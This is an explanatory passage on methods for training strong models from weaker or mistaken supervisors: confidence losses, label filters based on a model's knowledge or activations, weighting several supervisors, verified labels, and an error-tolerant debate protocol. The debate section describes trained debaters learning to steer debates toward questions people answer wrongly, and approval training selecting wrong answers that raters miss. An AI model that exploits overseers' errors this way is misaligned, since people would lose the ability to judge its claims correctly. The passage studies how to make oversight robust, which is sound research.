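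The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small, and it can also fail with a large student. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), GPT-2 supervised a much larger student, with 14 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions about short passages. GPT-2 was right 64.9% of the time. The student reached 65.9% with plain fine-tuning and 62.2% with the confidence loss. It reached 89.9% when trained on correct labels.

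When Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by putting the supervisor's verdict in the prompt, the confidence loss gave an average PGR of only 0.046 ± 0.108. The student probably learned quickly to repeat the verdict as its own answer, so the confidence term rewarded it for copying. Results varied, but the loss still helped on several tasks.

### Leaving out or replacing doubtful labels

The simplest filter keeps only the labels the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5–20% for each answer. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70–80% were. Filtering by confidence could not help with the misinformed supervisor, who is as confident about antibiotics as about everything else.

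#### Asking whether the student knows the answer

The selective method of Lang and colleagues looks at the student's knowledge instead of the supervisor's confidence.

1. The student answers science questions from a dataset called ARC, which has an answer key, and learns to predict which of its answers are right.
2. On the questions it is supposed to learn from the supervisor, the student's own answer replaces the supervisor's label wherever the predicted chance of being right is above 80%.
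3. Elsewhere, the label is nine parts the supervisor's label and one part the average label of similar questions.

The table shows the PGR when a 1.8-billion-parameter model supervised the 14-billion-parameter student. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about passages, and CosmosQA contains questions that need everyday reasoning about a text.

| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
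|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| ARC training alongside, no labels replaced | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Full selective method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The full method raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on each dataset. Much of that gain came from training the student on correct answers from ARC rather than from replacing the supervisor's labels. In the third row, the student trained on the ARC answers and the supervisor's unaltered labels, and it achieved about three quarters of the full gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. Plain fine-tuning and the confidence loss used no labels known to be correct.

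The method also depends on how well the student's predictions about its own answers carry over to new subjects. Lang and colleagues measured how often the student predicted a higher chance of success on a question it answered correctly than on one it got wrong. After training on ARC, it did so 89% of the time on SciQ and about 80% of the time on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On mathematics word problems the figure was 48%, close to the 50% that guessing would give, so the filter would have been useless there.

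The method does not try to recognize the supervisor's errors, so it could overrule the misinformed supervisor if the student knows about antibiotics. But the student learns what counts as a right answer from a key that people wrote. If those people share her false belief, the student's correct answers on the topic count as mistakes, and her labels stay in the data.

#### Reading the supervisor's activations

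*Trust Functions* filters the supervisor's answers on the assumption that its internal activations differ between right and wrong answers. The supervisor in these experiments is a small language model. It first answers questions that have an answer key, and a small network learns to predict, from its activations at the end of each answer, whether the answer is right. The network then scores the supervisor's answers to new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

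The table gives the students' accuracy. Each method of choosing labels supplied the same number of labels. Scores on chess puzzles before training were zero under the paper's evaluation method.

| Student and task | Before training | Labels chosen without a filter | Labels with the highest supervisor confidence | Labels chosen by activations | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 13B, general knowledge | 73.8% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
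| Qwen3 14B, general knowledge | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, competition mathematics | 18.9% | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| OLMo2 13B, chess puzzles | 0% | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 14B, chess puzzles | 0% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The first row is the best evidence that a filter can find errors the supervisor is confident about. Choosing labels by the supervisor's confidence hardly helped, while choosing them by activations worked nearly as well as using correct labels. The activations must therefore carry information about errors that is missing from the supervisor's confidence. In mathematics, unfiltered labels worked almost as well as filtered ones, even though the supervisor solved only about 4% of the problems itself.

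In chess, some students did better with filtered labels than with correct ones. The filter favored easier puzzles, which may have helped smaller students learn. It also kept some moves that count as wrong in the puzzle collection but that the chess engine Stockfish rated above the official answer.

The evidence does not extend to human supervisors, because a developer cannot read a person's activations and the paper leaves noisy human labels to future work. Even in a model, a false belief learned as firmly as a fact might leave no trace in the activations. The filter worked on new sets of questions in the same format, but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. Training the filter also requires an answer key, so it would learn to approve any misconception in the key.

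A filter that removes most wrong labels can still leave a systematic error intact. Suppose the misinformed supervisor labels 1,000 questions and gets all 200 on antibiotics wrong. A filter then removes 180 of the wrong labels and none of the right ones. About 98% of the remaining labels are correct, but all 20 on antibiotics are wrong. A student that gives the most common answer for each topic still gets every antibiotic question wrong. A pretrained student is more likely to answer correctly, because it sees a tenth as many wrong labels as it would without the filter. Removing the whole topic and letting the student rely on pretraining would be better still.

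#### Several supervisors and chains of supervisors

A student with several supervisors can learn which of them to follow. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs label distorted ones. The student was less accurate than the supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion.

The RAVEN method starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree. It then alternates between training the student on a weighted blend of the supervisors' labels and adjusting the weights so that the blend better fits the student's answers. In most cases, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the greatest weight. This works if the supervisors make different errors. If they share a misconception, the first examples include it, and the later adjustments give more weight to the supervisors that repeat it.

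A developer can also train a chain of models in which each student supervises a slightly larger one. Burns and colleagues improved results on chess puzzles by placing two models between the supervisor and the final student, but this helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modeling. With the activation filter at every step, a chain ending in Qwen3 14B solved 48.2% of chess puzzles, compared with 44.1% in one step. Because each student supervises the next, any error it learns can pass down the chain to the final student.

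### A small set of verified labels

Correct labels for even a few questions can settle things that no amount of unlabeled data can. Li and Cai show this for linear students under squared error. If g is the supervisor's answer, s the student's and f the truth, then

student's gain = average of g² − average of s² − 2 × average of f × (g − s)

A developer can calculate the first two averages from the predictions alone. The last one depends on the true answers, and each verified answer gives a direct measurement of it.

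In the two situations described earlier, the supervisor's answers are the same in both, and so are the student's, but the truth differs. The average of g² is 6 and the average of s² is 5. The average of f × (g − s) is 1 in the first situation and −1 in the second, so the gain is −1 in the first and 3 in the second. On any single question, f × (g − s) is 0.5 or 1.5 in the first situation and −0.5 or −1.5 in the second, so one error-free verified answer is enough to tell which situation holds.

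A developer usually needs more verified answers. Suppose the product has a standard deviation of 1 across questions. Estimating its average with a standard error of half the average's distance from the break-even point then takes about 16 verified answers if the true gain is 1, and about 400 if it is 0.2.

Choosing how much weight to give each of several supervisors also takes few labels. Li and Cai show that with m supervisors, at most m − 1 averages are missing, however many parameters the student has. Even fewer may be missing if the developer knows exactly how the supervisors were trained. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better. Their results assume that the student's settings do not depend on the labels, so they do not apply if the developer picks a new stopping point for each blend of supervisors.

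If all the supervisors make the same error, choosing among them does not remove it, because every weighted average of their answers contains it. To avoid the error, the student has to learn from the verified labels themselves. In the example with 1,000 topics, the misinformed supervisor was wrong about 200. Suppose the developer verifies the labels of randomly chosen questions, and the student follows a verified label over the supervisor's on the same topic.

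| Verified labels | Share of topics covered | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% |
| 300 | 26% | 85% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 99% |

If a supervisor's false beliefs all follow from one idea, such as that antibiotics kill viruses, a student that recognizes this might need only a few verified labels to avoid copying her errors. The number of verified labels needed depends on how many separate misconceptions she has, and much less on how many of her labels are wrong.

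Verified labels can also help a developer set a filter. *Trust Functions* describes a procedure that finds the share of wrong labels among the n checked ones that pass the filter and adds a safety margin of

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the accepted chance that the true share exceeds the total. With 300 checked labels and δ = 5%, the margin is about seven percentage points. In a test with a limit of 10% wrong labels, the procedure kept 16.1% of the supervisor's labels and the actual error rate stayed under the limit. This simple form of the margin ignores the fact that the developer tries many settings of the filter on the same checked labels. It also limits only how many labels are wrong, so all of the remaining errors could still come from one false belief.

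### Debate that allows for wrong answers

A developer can change the questions people are asked rather than what the student learns from their answers. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for and against a claim and break it into smaller questions until a person can answer them. Asking the same question several times can correct for random errors but not for systematic ones, which come back every time, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

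In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a version of debate that tolerates such errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One system, Alice, argues that the claim is true, and the other, Bob, that it is false. The debate has two additional rules:

- Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable, but no more than a fraction ε of all questions.
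- Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the person's answer with any other.

If both systems play perfectly, Alice wins only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. Suppose ε is 1% and each kind of question makes up 0.1% of the total, so Bob can change the answers to ten kinds. If Alice's claim rests on one answer, Bob changes it and wins, even if the answer was correct. If her claim needs only a majority of 21 answers, each to a different kind of question, and all 21 favor her, Bob can change ten and she still wins with eleven.

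This method handles random and systematic errors in the same way. If questions about antibiotics and viral illness make up less than 1% of the total, Bob can mark the whole topic, and Alice can't win the debate by relying on people's misconceptions about it.

A rule that covers every possible question would be too large to write down. The proposal is instead to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate, ask it about each question separately and reset it every time. Checking a sample of questions shows whether Cliff marks too many of them. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and UK AISI has no solution to this yet. It is also unclear how well the guarantee holds for systems with limited computing power.

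#### Which questions count

The main difficulty is deciding which questions to count when measuring ε. The error rate on the questions people normally receive may understate the error rate in trained debates, because training rewards debaters for winning and they may learn to steer the debate towards questions people get wrong. Training on approval similarly selects the wrong answers that raters miss. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions and half of the questions in trained debates come from that 1%, people are wrong about half the time in those debates. UK AISI therefore warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions does not make debate safe.

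Developers can see which questions come up in trained debates, so they can measure ε on those. But people may be wrong on far more of these questions than the assumed fraction ε. If developers instead measure ε on ordinary questions, and the debate stays almost entirely within a small fraction of them, Bob may be able to change nearly every answer, and Alice could lose even when the claim is true.

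A reader of the proposal raised a related objection. If a claim is about whether one particular program ever stops running, the relevant questions are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob could mark all of them. The same could happen with a claim about a rare disease. The objection assumes that Bob chooses what to mark after seeing the claim, as he does in the proposal.

The reader also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the correct answers. A reply on the same page suggests comparing people's usual answers with those of expert teams who have more time, although this requires knowing which questions to sample. Another suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it slightly. A value chosen this way could still be smaller than the share of questions people get wrong.
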